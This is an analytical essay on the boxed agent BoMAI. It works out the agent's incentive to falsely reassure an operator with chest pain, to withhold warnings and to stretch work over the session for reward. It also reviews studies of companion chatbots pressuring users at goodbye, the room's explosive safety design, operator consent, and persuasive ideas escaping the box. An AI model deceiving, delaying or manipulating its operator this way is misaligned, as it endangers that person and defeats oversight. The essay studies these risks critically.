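In the example this is 15 × 0.8 = 12.0. If the operator's reaction is uncertain, the gain must be multiplied by how much the lie changes the chance that they leave. If the operator would leave 90% of the time after a yes and 40% of the time after a no, the lie is worth 12.0 × 0.5 = 6.0.

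The gain is largest early in the episode and with generous operators. Operators can't easily offset it by rewarding honesty, because the most they can give for an honest warning is 1. Suppose an operator would type 1 for a warning and 0 for false reassurance. By being honest, the agent would gain 1 at that timestep and lose $n\,\bar{r}$ afterwards, so it would tell the truth only at the nineteenth or twentieth timestep.

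The agent doesn't need to know any medicine to do this. Answering "no" keeps the operator in the room whether the trouble is indigestion or a heart attack, so the operator learns nothing about their symptoms from the answer. The agent also has a reason to withhold any other remark that would sensibly make an operator leave, such as that they seem tired or that a colleague ought to check the last result. An agent that could finish the work at the third timestep has a reason to spread it over all twenty. Such delays would probably be a much more common problem than medical emergencies.

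Dai said the example was maybe not a big deal, but it led Cohen to concede that BoMAI suits only tasks the operator can reward without leaving. That is a fair reply about BoMAI's uses, since sensible designers wouldn't use it as a doctor. But the concession doesn't help an operator who falls ill during a session about something else and has nobody else to ask.

The operator's health matters to the agent only while the operator is needed to enter rewards. Suppose that without treatment the operator will collapse just after entering the eleventh reward. Lying still earns the agent 8.8, more than twice as much as telling the truth. The agent would have a reason to suggest rest or an aspirin if that helped the operator reach the twentieth reward, but no reason to care whether the operator survived after that.

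The remaining rewards don't have to be zero. The safety argument requires only that nothing outside the room can change them, and any fixed number would meet that condition. If the software entered $f$ at each remaining timestep, the agent would gain $n(\bar{r} - f)$ by keeping the operator. With $f$ at 0.8, the agent in the example would gain nothing by lying. But it would still gain by keeping an operator who was going to give 0.9, or by driving out one who was going to give 0.5, perhaps by inventing a medical emergency.

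### One reward for the whole session

Later in the same discussion, Dai suggested that the operator needn't score every timestep, because BoMAI picks its policy for the whole episode at the start. The operator could enter a single total reward at any time, or enter several and have only the last one count. Dai thought this would remove the incentive to keep the operator in the room as long as possible, and would partly address the medical example. In Cohen's version, entering the single reward ends the episode. The published design still has a reward at every timestep.

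To compare the two rules, suppose the operator marks the whole session out of 20 and would give it 16.

| After the medical question | Agent's total with a reward at every timestep | Agent's total with one reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent says yes; the operator enters a score and leaves | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| The agent says yes; the operator leaves at once without scoring | 3.2 | 0 |
| The agent says no; the operator stays to the end | 16.0 | 16.0 |

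With one reward, BoMAI gains nothing from the lie as long as the operator enters a score when leaving. But lying and telling the truth are then only tied, and BoMAI breaks ties arbitrarily. If a little gratitude for the warning leads the operator to enter 17, telling the truth becomes the best policy.

However, somebody with chest pains may not stop to enter a score. Dai's version can handle this if the operator has already typed a provisional score, which would then stand. Cohen's version can't, because the first score ends the session. Let $a$ be the chance that the operator enters a score before leaving, $S_{\text{now}}$ the score they would give now, and $S_{\text{later}}$ the score the agent expects if it keeps them. Under Cohen's version, the agent strictly prefers the truth only when

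$$a\,S_{\text{now}} > S_{\text{later}}$$

If $a$ is 0.9 and both scores are 16, the left side is 14.4 and the agent again gains by lying, this time by 1.6. The timing of the question matters more. At the fifth timestep the agent may have done little of the work, and a fair operator might give it 6. Lying would then gain the agent 10 even if the operator were certain to enter a score, which is not much less than the 12.0 it gains under the original rule.

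So with a single reward, the agent has an incentive to keep the operator only until they enter a high score, rather than until the end. This is an improvement because the agent might get that score early. Under Cohen's version, it then has no further use for the operator. Under Dai's, it might gain by hurrying them out before they reconsider and lower the score.

The single reward also makes slow manipulation slightly more attractive. In the earlier ten-step episode, the manipulative policy earned only 9.5 because it spent two steps winning the operator's loyalty. If only the final judgment counts, those steps don't reduce the reward, and the policy earns the full 10. But the agent would learn from one score per session instead of twenty, so it would probably be slower to discover what influences the operator.

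### What the time limit bounds

Limiting an episode's length also limits what the agent can gain by keeping the operator inside, which is at most 1 for each remaining timestep. Halving the episode from twenty timesteps to ten cuts the gain from the lie at the fifth timestep by two thirds, from 12.0 to 4.0. Once the last timestep is over, the agent has no reason to delay the operator or make them promise to come back.

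The limit does much less to reduce the harm. If twenty timesteps take two hours, an operator who believes the false "no" could stay for another ninety minutes, and an untreated heart attack or stroke can kill in that time. Under the single-reward rule, the limit also gives the agent a reason to press for a score as the end approaches, if a session that ends without one counts as 0.

### Chatbots that answer a goodbye

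BoMAI could act on these incentives only if a machine can talk people into staying. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studies chatbots that companies market as friends, partners or sources of support. Most of these companies make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they gain when a user stays longer.

In the audit, GPT-4o posed as a user of six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye put emotional pressure on the user to stay, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this. The audit doesn't establish whether the companies designed the pressuring replies or the models learned them in training.

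In an experiment, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. They then sent a farewell and received one of six replies. They could end the conversation with a prominent button or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average time before leaving | Average number of further messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
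| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretending to grab the person's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that it never got an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the person is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that it exists only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. De Freitas and his co-authors read 250 of the conversations in which the person had sent at least one more message, and in 75.4% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many carried on out of politeness, even when the chatbot claimed to be holding them by the arm. The hint kept people talking by making them curious, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

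The hint also caused the least resentment. In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the exchanges and said how they would react. They recognised the hint as manipulative, but it made them no more inclined to give up the app or complain about it than a neutral ending did. The plea and the arm-grabbing made them considerably more inclined to do both. BoMAI would presumably learn to arouse the operator's curiosity for the same reason, and an operator trained to walk out at the first threat would stay because a hint contains no threat.

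These delays are short, and nobody in the study had an urgent reason to leave. The comparison also somewhat favours the hint, because almost any unfinished remark invites a reply, while a plain goodbye closes a conversation. But each message from BoMAI would only have to keep the operator in the room for one more timestep, after which BoMAI could print another.

The researchers made participants send a farewell and wait for the answer. BoMAI's operator can press the button without typing a goodbye, which gives the agent no chance to reply. The operator might still type one. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three chatbot datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

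### Robots that told people to continue

Older experiments tested whether people would obey a machine that told them to stay. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) asked volunteers at the University of Manitoba to rename computer files for up to 80 minutes. The researchers told them three times that they could leave at any time. When a volunteer tried to stop, the experimenter responded with up to four increasingly firm prods, ending with the statement that the experiment required them to continue. The experimenter was a man in a lab coat for half of the volunteers and, for the rest, a 58-centimetre robot with a childlike voice that someone in the next room secretly controlled.

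Among the man's volunteers, 86% stayed to the end, compared with 46% of the robot's. *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), by two of the researchers, describes how people argued with the robot and proposed compromises, then often went back to renaming files. Some said afterwards that they had thought the robot might be broken.

The experiment had no group that could stop without any prodding, so it doesn't show how many people would have finished anyway. It's also unclear whom they were obeying. IEEE Spectrum's *Study suggests that you will obey your future robot boss* quotes the paper's suggestion that people may have shifted the authority from the robot to a person. That would make sense, since the university had put the robot in charge. BoMAI's operator would also know that their employer had put them in the room.

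In later experiments, reported in *Please continue, we need more data* (2016), Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues again found that about half of the participants kept working for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. They detected no effect of the robot's type of body or apparent autonomy, and suggest that its perceived authority may matter more. If so, BoMAI's lack of a body would offer little protection.

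Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) repeated the file-renaming task with the humanoid robot Pepper in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*. This time 63% of people obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed a human. According to SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss*, people renamed an average of 224 files under the robot and 355 under the human. A reluctant operator might likewise stay but give lower scores. This would reduce $\bar{r}$, so BoMAI would gain less from a resentful operator than from one who is glad to stay.

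Pressing BoMAI's button stops the agent from getting more reward, so it is a little like switching off a machine that objects. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* describes a German study in which 89 students worked with a small robot and then had the chance to turn it off. In 43 cases the robot said it was afraid of the dark and begged them not to. The World Economic Forum (2018) reported that thirteen people left it on, and that people who heard the objection took about three times as long to decide. Most switched it off, and nobody had told them that they had to. BoMAI would gain from the same plea if it predicted that the operator would hesitate for another timestep.

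### When the exit is free in practice

The Manitoba volunteers were reminded three times that they could leave, yet nearly half of those with the robot stayed to the end. A right to withdraw, which any ethics committee would presumably require, therefore isn't enough if the agent can respond each time the operator tries to use it. Operators are much freer to leave if they can do so without announcing it, giving a reason or losing anything. An employer who treats short sessions as wasted puts pressure on the operator to stay even before the agent writes anything.

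Designers could measure part of this by timing how long operators take to get out after deciding to leave, both with BoMAI and with a program that only says goodbye. If the times are about the same, the agent probably isn't delaying operators who have decided to leave.

But the operator in Dai's example never decides to leave. The door would open at once, but the agent is their only source of advice about leaving, and it gets more reward if they stay. Their choice is free only if it doesn't depend on what the agent prints. They could agree in advance to leave at the first worrying symptom, whatever appears on the screen, or the designers could add a monitor who can open the door. An operator who follows such a rule will sometimes end a session over a harmless symptom, such as indigestion.

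## What the operator's safety and consent require

A rule about when to leave protects the operator only if the door works and the operator can still use it. Cohen and colleagues explain in detail how their room would stop information from escaping, and even consider the neutrinos that a human body blocks, but they cover the operator's physical safety in half a sentence.

### A glass box wired to explode

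The operator works in an airtight glass box inside two concrete boxes, one within the other, with a near-vacuum between each box and the next. The outer concrete box has a Faraday cage, which blocks radio waves. An airtight door leads through each layer. The computer is in the wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen through the glass but can't reach the machine. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford to build all this.

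The operator types by blocking laser beams that cross the box. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen imagined a few dozen beams in a row, perhaps with each pair standing for a key. One more beam is the exit button. Blocking it ends the episode, disarms a set of explosives, lets air into the near-vacuum layers and unlocks the doors.

The explosives are there in case something breaks the seal. Sensors measure the pressure in both near-vacuum layers. If it rises in either, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure, including the operator. Cohen also suggested in the thread that a sound meter in the wall could set off the explosives if the noise got too loud. The papers leave out this trigger, which an operator could have set off by banging on the glass for help.

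The design is only a sketch, and it lists the contents of the box as "a human (and some clothes)". The designers would presumably add a chair, water, a toilet and medicine. The structure itself is also dangerous. The air inside presses outwards on each square metre of glass with about the weight of ten tonnes, and there is almost no pressure outside to balance it. If a pane broke, the sudden loss of pressure could kill the operator even without explosives.

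The normal way out is also dangerous because it lets air into the near-vacuum layers, and a rise in pressure there sets off the explosives. The operator survives each exit only if the system disarms the explosives first.

### Safer than a coal mine?

Cohen and colleagues say the operator's occupational hazard is "much slimmer than that for a coal miner or an astronaut". Cohen and colleagues repeated this unchanged in 2021. They give no failure rate for the explosives, so the most we can do is work out how reliable the system would have to be. Suppose an operator works 250 episodes a year, a false trigger always kills them, and the room has no other hazards. To match a job in which a worker's yearly chance of death is $R$, the chance of a false trigger in one episode must be

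$$p = \frac{R}{250}$$

The US mine safety regulator, MSHA, publishes deaths per 200,000 hours worked, about the hours 100 full-time workers work in a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) gives the figure for all workers.

| US workers | Deaths per 100,000 full-time workers a year | False triggers allowed in 10 million episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
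| Coal miners, fiscal year 2019 | 19.4 | 7.8 |
| Coal miners, fiscal year 2021 | 22.5 | 9.0 |
| Coal miners, fiscal year 2024 | 17.4 | 7.0 |
| Coal miners, fiscal year 2025 | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| All workers, 2024 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

The coal figures vary a lot because so few miners die each year, only five in fiscal year 2025. Pooling the years from 2019 to 2025 gives about 16 deaths per 100,000, which corresponds to six false triggers in 10 million episodes. To make the hazard "much slimmer", say a tenth of that, the system would have to fire falsely less than once in 10 million episodes.

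Keeping the operator safer than an astronaut is a far easier standard to meet. The Space Shuttle flew 135 missions and lost two crews, so an astronaut who flew once a year would have had about a 1.5% chance of dying each year. An operator's room could have nearly 600 false triggers in 10 million episodes and still match that risk.

The operator does desk work, unlike a coal miner, but the proposed room adds risks of fire, explosion and lack of oxygen that are rare in offices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5,070 fatal work injuries in 2024, only 12 of them in computer and mathematical occupations. Explosions and fires killed 93 workers that year, and lack of oxygen killed 35.

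Careful engineering might still make the claim true. The international standard IEC 61508 has a top grade for safety electronics that work continuously, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Over a 2,000-hour working year, that would mean fewer than two deaths per 100,000 operators. But the explosives have to meet two conflicting demands, since they must fire whenever the seal breaks and never fire otherwise. Let $f$ be the chance that a pressure sensor falsely reports a leak during an episode, and $q$ the chance that it misses a real one. If both are small and the sensors fail independently, then approximately:

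| When the explosives fire | Chance of a false trigger | Chance of missing a leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor reports a leak | $f$ | $q$ |
| Either of two sensors does | $2f$ | $q^2$ |
| Both of two sensors do | $f^2$ | $2q$ |
| At least two of three sensors do | $3f^2$ | $3q^2$ |

If $f$ is one in 10,000, a single sensor would give 1,000 false triggers in 10 million episodes, and the two-out-of-three rule would give 0.3. The second figure assumes that the sensors fail independently, but a tremor or a fault in the disarming step could affect all of them at once. A real leak, such as one from a worn seal, would also kill an operator who had done nothing wrong, so the operator's risk includes leaks as well as false triggers.

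Testing could not easily settle the matter either. To be 95% confident that the rate of false triggers was below seven in 10 million, engineers would need about 4.3 million trials without one, which would take 17,000 years at 250 trials a year. Faster tests on an empty room would help, but the designers would still have to rely mostly on calculation. Making the operator safer than a miner is a plausible target, but for now there is no evidence for the claim that the operator is safer.

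### Air for one person

A commenter in the thread pointed out that the room would need cooling and fresh air, and that anything supplying them from outside could also carry information. Cohen replied that nothing would cool the room "except maybe some ice on the floor", and that an oxygen tank could go inside. But neither would remove the carbon dioxide the operator exhales, which becomes a problem before the lack of oxygen does.

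If the box holds $V$ litres of air and the operator exhales $g$ litres of carbon dioxide a minute, the time for its share of the air to rise from $c_0$ to $c$ is

$$t = \frac{V\,(c - c_0)}{g}$$

The papers give no size for the box. The table assumes that the air in the box starts at the outdoor level of 0.04% carbon dioxide and that the operator exhales 0.3 litres of the gas a minute. A box of 30 cubic metres is the size of a small office, and one of 10 cubic metres is the size of a large cupboard.

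| Carbon dioxide | Time in 30 cubic metres | Time in 10 cubic metres | What the level means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1 hour | 20 minutes | common in stuffy rooms |
| 0.5% | 7.7 hours | 2.6 hours | US legal limit for the average over an eight-hour shift |
| 3% | 49 hours | 16 hours | recommended US limit for 15 minutes |
| 4% | 66 hours | 22 hours | immediately dangerous to life or health |

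The legal limit comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, and the two higher levels come from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. Somebody sitting and working exhales about 0.3 litres a minute. Someone lying still exhales nearer 0.2 litres, and someone pacing might exhale about 0.6 litres. Moving an arm through laser beams all day would presumably raise the operator's rate a little.

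An eight-hour session in the larger box would stay within the legal limit. The level would pass 0.5% shortly before the end, but the average over the session would be about 0.28%.

The operator's judgment might suffer earlier. Satish and colleagues (2012), in *Is CO2 an Indoor Pollutant?*, tested 22 people and found worse decision-making at 0.1% carbon dioxide and much worse at 0.25%, a level the larger box would reach in three and a half hours. Scully and colleagues (2019) found no steady decline in "astronaut-like subjects" at levels up to 0.5%. The evidence is mixed, but the operator has more reason than most people to want fresh air, because the job is to spot bad arguments.

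In the larger box, oxygen would fall below 19.5%, OSHA's threshold for oxygen-deficient air, after about 19 hours. Cohen's tank would help then, but a leak would make a fire more likely. In 1967, three Apollo 1 astronauts died during a ground test when fire broke out in a sealed cabin full of pure oxygen and the pressure held the hatch shut. About nine kilograms of melting ice would absorb the heat one person gives off in eight hours. The most useful addition would be a chemical that absorbs carbon dioxide, like those carried on submarines and spacecraft, and it would not need a pipe through the wall.

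In a session of a few hours, the air would probably kill the operator only if the door failed to open. If rescuers then drilled through the outer concrete, they would let air into the near-vacuum and set off the explosives, which the published design can disarm only with the beam inside the glass box. A switch outside the room to disarm the explosives would solve this. It needn't weaken the seal, because it would send a signal in without letting anything out.

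### An operator who collapses

Safety rules for dangerous enclosed workplaces rely on someone outside. OSHA's standard 1910.146, on permit-required confined spaces, covers tanks, vaults and similar places where the air may become unsafe or a worker may become trapped. The employer must test the air and keep at least one attendant outside while anyone is working inside. The attendant stays in contact with the worker, watches for signs that a hazard is affecting their behaviour, orders them out if needed and calls for rescue. The worker normally wears a harness with a line so people outside can pull them out.

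This standard may not legally apply to BoMAI's room, because it defines a confined space as one not designed for continuous occupation, and the room is designed for somebody to work in. OSHA's standard 1910.36, on exits, is harder to avoid. Workers must be able to open an exit door from the inside at all times without keys, tools or special knowledge, and the door must not have any device that could obstruct the exit if the device fails. BoMAI's doors stay locked until a machine has disarmed the explosives and filled the near-vacuum layers.

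Both rules clash with the purpose of the room, though the attendant is the greater problem. The attendant needs to hear the operator's voice, see them move or measure their pulse, but Cohen and colleagues want to block all such signals. They would even add random vibrations to the solid support under the box so that an operator couldn't send a message by stamping. A cry for help could also be a coded message from an operator under the agent's influence. The designers can't let out only the genuine cries, because the agent could persuade the operator to fake one.

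An operator who faints can't block the exit beam unless they fall across it. Each timestep needs a typed reply and a reward, so the episode also stalls, and only the time limit can end it.

If an episode lasts $T$ minutes and a collapse is equally likely at any moment, the average wait for the clock to run out is

$$\frac{T}{2}$$

If an operator collapses at a random moment in a two-hour episode, an average of one hour remains, and only about 4% of collapses would fall within the last five minutes. After a cardiac arrest, the chance of survival drops by roughly 7% to 10% for each minute without resuscitation, so nearly all operators who had one would die if nobody came in before the end. The papers say only that the operator may leave when time runs out, and don't provide for anyone to come in and check even then.

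The conflict is only partial, because the design already lets out one signal. When the operator blocks the exit beam, people outside learn that the session has ended and when. In a two-hour episode timed to the second, the end time carries about 13 bits of information. This doesn't weaken the safety argument, because the remaining rewards are already fixed at 0. A medical alarm could work the same way. If a sensor detected that the operator had stopped moving or breathing normally, the software would first end the episode and then alert a rescue team. The agent would therefore gain nothing from what the rescuers did.

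Such an alarm wouldn't detect that an operator is conscious but confused, frightened or deeply persuaded of something false. An attendant or a monitor might notice this from the person's behaviour, but a pulse sensor probably wouldn't detect it.

### Harm to the operator's mind

Nobody has studied people in the operator's job, so the best evidence comes from studies of people who read disturbing material for a living and people who talk to chatbots a lot.

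Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, and some spend their shifts looking at violence and abuse. In *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (2024), Spence, Bifulco and colleagues surveyed just over 200 of them. More than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Moderators tended to fare worse if they saw distressing material more often and better if they had supportive colleagues. The survey can't show how much of the distress came from the job. Still, the finding about colleagues is discouraging for an operator who works alone and may not be allowed to talk about the sessions afterwards.

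AI red-teamers try to provoke models into harmful behaviour so that developers can fix it. Their work is closer to the operator's because they take part in the conversation. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, by Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), argues that taking part can cause harms of its own, since a red-teamer may have to imagine being an abuser and write as one. The paper compares red-teaming with the work of actors, therapists and conflict photographers, whose professions have developed ways to step out of a role and recover. It argues for protecting red-teamers but doesn't measure how many are harmed.

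BoMAI's operator wouldn't usually need to provoke anything, and most sessions might be pleasant, but pleasant sessions could make the operator dependent on the agent. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or voice, with different kinds of conversation. The assigned conditions had small and mixed effects. But people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people at the end. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have used it more. Participants had to spend only about five minutes a day on it, whereas an operator might spend hours.

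Severe crises seem to be rare among ordinary users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With more than 800 million weekly users at the time, 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. These figures don't show whether ChatGPT caused any of the crises, because many people in a population that large would have been in crisis anyway. Whatever the cause, an employer with many operators should expect that one of them will eventually have such a crisis.

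A 2026 study, *Who's in Charge?*, is more worrying for BoMAI because it includes users' ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but more often in personal ones, and the problem had grown over time. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this harm. BoMAI learns from its operators' ratings. If they also rate such conversations more highly, it will learn to produce them more often, and the operators will report that the sessions are going well.

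In the proposed room, mental harm could also become physical, because breaking the glass sets off the explosives and so gives a despairing operator a means of suicide. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 263 suicides among fatal work injuries in 2024, about twice as many as the deaths from explosions, fires and lack of oxygen combined. An employer that took mental health seriously would not put an isolated person in such a room.

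### Agreeing to enter and being free to stop

The Nuremberg Code, a set of rules for experiments on people that American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, requires consent without force, deceit or duress. The subject must also be "at liberty to bring the experiment to an end" if they reach a physical or mental state where continuing seems impossible. The scientist in charge must be ready to stop the experiment if there is good reason to think that continuing would cause injury or death. BoMAI's exit beam gives the operator the liberty to stop, at least in principle. But a scientist outside the sealed room can't fulfil the duty to step in, because no sign of trouble would reach them.

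The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, revised in October 2024, gives participants more protection. They may withdraw at any time without reprisal, even if they have not reached any kind of limit. Researchers must monitor the risks continuously. If a participant depends on the researcher, somebody independent should ask for consent. This rule fits many operators, because they would be employees of the organisation that built the room.

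Both codes concern medical research, but the designers expect to fix problems such as deception by trial and error in the early sessions. Operators in those sessions are experimental subjects, whatever their contracts call them, if the designers learn what to fix from the harm the operators suffer. An employer would therefore find it hard to argue that these operators are simply doing a job.

The designers also cannot tell operators everything that might happen. Cohen expected a generally intelligent agent to cause "unprecedented mental states in humans". An honest consent form would have to include this and his admission that the design guarantees nothing about the operator. Test pilots have volunteered for unknown risks, and a well-informed adult could reasonably accept some of them. But the explosives are different, because they are meant to destroy the room with a person inside if the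 seal breaks. The same system erases the computer's memory, so part of the purpose is presumably to stop the operator from carrying anything out of the room. It is hard to imagine an ethics committee approving that, even with the operator's signed consent.

### Consent to being manipulated

Researchers sometimes get people's permission to deceive them. US federal rules exempt certain brief, harmless behavioural experiments from full review if participants agree beforehand that researchers may mislead them. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to explain any deception as early as feasible and to let people withdraw their data. It also forbids deceiving people about research likely to cause pain or severe emotional distress.

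Debriefing works because the researcher knows which statements were false, but after a session with BoMAI, nobody may know. The designers could tell an operator that the agent had a motive to flatter and mislead them, and experts could check the transcript but might also miss a convincing mistake. Even correcting a known falsehood isn't always enough. In a 1975 experiment, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave students invented scores for telling real suicide notes from fake ones, then revealed that the scores meant nothing. The scores still influenced the students' opinions of their own ability. Explaining how such beliefs persist largely removed the effect, so a debriefing should probably cover how persuasion works as well as what was false.

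Prior consent could reasonably cover manipulation aimed at a higher score. An operator who knows that the agent may exaggerate, and who can leave at any time, is in much the same position as a volunteer in a deception experiment. That consent is harder to rely on when the manipulation changes whether the operator wants to leave. The earlier agreement is acceptable in large part because the operator is free to withdraw, and this kind of manipulation removes that freedom even though the operator can still open the door. The agent has an incentive to attempt it because it loses the remaining rewards when the operator leaves.

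Advance consent to losing the wish to leave seems too weak for BoMAI's operator. Surgery is the best counterexample to the idea that consent must be revocable throughout, since we accept the consent a patient gave that morning even though they can't withdraw it under general anaesthetic. But the patient knows roughly what the surgeon will do, and the surgeon works for the patient's benefit while a team watches them both. BoMAI's operator can't know what the agent will print, and nobody is watching while the agent works for the score.

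A person can, however, use advance consent to protect themselves. Before entering, the operator could agree that the designers will honour any wish to leave and refuse any request to extend the session. If the agent tricks the operator into leaving, they lose only an afternoon's work, but if it tricks them into staying, its influence continues and an illness may go untreated. The designers should therefore keep to the agreement even when the agent caused the wish to leave or the wish to stay is sincere.

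The same problem returns with the next session, because the operator may want to go back for reasons the agent gave them. Persuasion by AI can last for weeks, so one night may not be long enough to reconsider. Waiting a month between sessions would be impractical for a regular job. A reasonable substitute would be a conversation with someone independent who could refuse to let the operator return, although a cheerful and devoted operator might pass it easily.

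### Minimum conditions

The following conditions are inferences from the hazards and codes above. Cohen and colleagues don't state them, and no standard has been written for a room like this.

- A leak should end the episode and must not set off explosives. The agent would then get no further reward, so the incentive argument would still hold, though anything already leaked could spread.
- The room should carry enough air, with something to absorb carbon dioxide, to last well beyond the time limit. Rescuers need a way to open it from outside.
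- If the operator collapses, the episode should end automatically and help should arrive within minutes. Designers who can't arrange this should use very short sessions and exclude anyone with a known risk of sudden illness, though that would still leave some danger.
- The operator should be able to leave without giving a reason or losing pay, and nothing they agree to inside should make the session longer.
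- Somebody with no stake in the project should obtain consent before each session and have the power to send the operator home.
- The employer should pay for a debriefing and for psychological care afterwards, including for operators who quit. It should keep checking on them for months, since neither dependence nor a false belief need show on the day.
- No person should enter if a program can score the task. The Nuremberg Code permits experiments on people only when other methods can't produce the results.

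## What the operator carries out of the room

An operator who gets home unharmed still believes whatever the agent has persuaded them of. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a nation wanting extra security could put the room on the far side of the moon. That would make a leak less dangerous, but the operator would still eventually bring those beliefs back to Earth.

Some of what the operator brings out harms mainly the operator. Some harms other people, through what the operator does next.

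| What leaves the room | Who suffers | How anyone might find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A false belief | the operator | an expert reads the transcript and spots the mistake |
| Distress | the operator | the operator tells somebody |
| Dependence on the agent | the operator | difficult, since the operator will report that the sessions are going well |
| Bad advice | people the operator advises or treats | the advice fails |
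| A flawed design | everyone who relies on the finished product | possibly only when it breaks |
| A persuasive bad idea | people who come to believe it, and those they affect | possibly nobody, because the believers think it is true |

A single mistake can do both kinds of harm, as when a doctor believes in a useless treatment and prescribes it. BoMAI receives its last reward before the door opens, so any effect it has afterwards is a side effect.

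### No reason to cause harm and none to avoid it

In Cohen and colleagues' causal diagram of the design, the room influences the outside world between episodes because the operator walks out. Their theorem concerns influence that comes back as reward within the same episode. Once BoMAI has a benign world-model, it has no reason to cause or prevent harm outside the room.

Suppose an operator asks for a cheap way to clean drinking water. One method is safe and would score 0.90. Another looks a little simpler and would score 0.92, but it leaves a slow poison in the water that the operator can't detect from the description. BoMAI prints the second method. An agent trying to poison a city would do the same, but BoMAI would switch to the safe method if the operator would score it higher.

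This difference matters a lot. Suppose one in 1,000 of the answers that would earn the top score is dangerous. A hostile agent would choose a dangerous one every time, while BoMAI would choose one about once in 1,000 sessions, as long as danger and score are unrelated. Over 250 sessions, BoMAI would still have a 22% chance of giving at least one dangerous answer. The real figure could be higher, because an answer that leaves out its own risks may look tidier, or lower, because experts sometimes recognise danger and mark it down.

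Replacing the operator with a machine wouldn't solve this. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen described a version with nobody in the room. Equipment would use BoMAI's text as a recipe for a protein, make the protein, measure some property of it and enter the reward. He added that this example "invites renewed focus on the impermeability of the box". Somebody would presumably still want to take the protein out and use it.

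### An idea that spreads without the agent aiming at it

Wei Dai raised a more alarming side effect in the same discussion, and Cohen paid him a $40 prize for it. Dai worried that whatever makes the operator type a 1 might also have powerful effects outside the room, even though the agent hadn't chosen it for those effects. It might, for example, be a "virulent memetic virus", an idea that spreads from person to person.

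Cohen compared this with the first nuclear reaction, which produced unprecedented temperatures. People were right to wonder whether the atmosphere would ignite, he wrote, and we would be right to ask a similar question about the mental states that a generally intelligent agent will cause. He thought the worry was mostly that those states would be new, since the agent doesn't select them for their outside effects. He also pointed out that no design could rule out side effects altogether, because the agent is useful only through them; a cure, for example, has to leave the room to help anyone.

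Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists could calculate that burning air would lose energy faster than it released it. The comparison is less reassuring than it might seem because nobody can do a similar calculation for a persuaded operator.

Dai said his concern was that an operator won over by the kind of world view he had described might want to share it, which is more specific than a concern about unprecedented mental states. Cohen found it plausible that the agent would make operators "devoted" to it in some sense. But he argued that most people with an unusual motive can't take over the world or cause an extinction, and that BoMAI has no incentive to teach them how. His general principle was that surprising things happen when something is optimising for them and don't happen otherwise, though he called this only a default until somebody looks more closely.

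Dai replied that he feared bad but extremely persuasive ideas that permanently limit what humanity can achieve, rather than an operator who seizes power. A good long-term future may require whoever is in charge to have answered a number of moral and philosophical questions correctly, and a wrong answer that spreads easily enough could prevent that. Cohen restated the feared outcome as an idea so virulent that it entrenches absurd values in enough powerful people. He thought history might help judge how surprising that would be, and said that Christianity was neither virulent nor harmful enough to count. Both agreed that a superintelligence trying to bring this about would probably succeed, but they disagreed about how likely it is to happen by accident, when a superintelligence is only trying to make one person in a closed room love it.

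Cohen's principle works well against harms that require many separate steps. An operator who wanted to conquer the world would need money, allies, skill and luck, and the agent would have supplied none of them. An idea needs much less, because words chosen to convince one person will probably convince some others too. It would hardly be a coincidence if the idea began to spread.

Whether the idea goes further depends on how many new believers each believer makes. If a believer tells $c$ people and each of them is convinced with probability $p$, that number is

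$$R = c\,p$$

When $R$ is below 1, the idea eventually stops spreading, after an average of $R/(1-R)$ people beyond the operator have come to believe it. If each believer tells ten people and each listener has a 5% chance of being convinced, $R$ is 0.5 and the idea spreads to an average of one person beyond the operator. If the chance is 12%, $R$ is 1.2 and the idea can keep spreading until it runs out of receptive people.

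The value of $p$ may be low, because the operator spent hours with a brilliant persuader who knew their history, while their friends hear only a second-hand account. But a published transcript would preserve the agent's exact words. The operators might also be influential, since Cohen talked of sending in an eminent cancer researcher.

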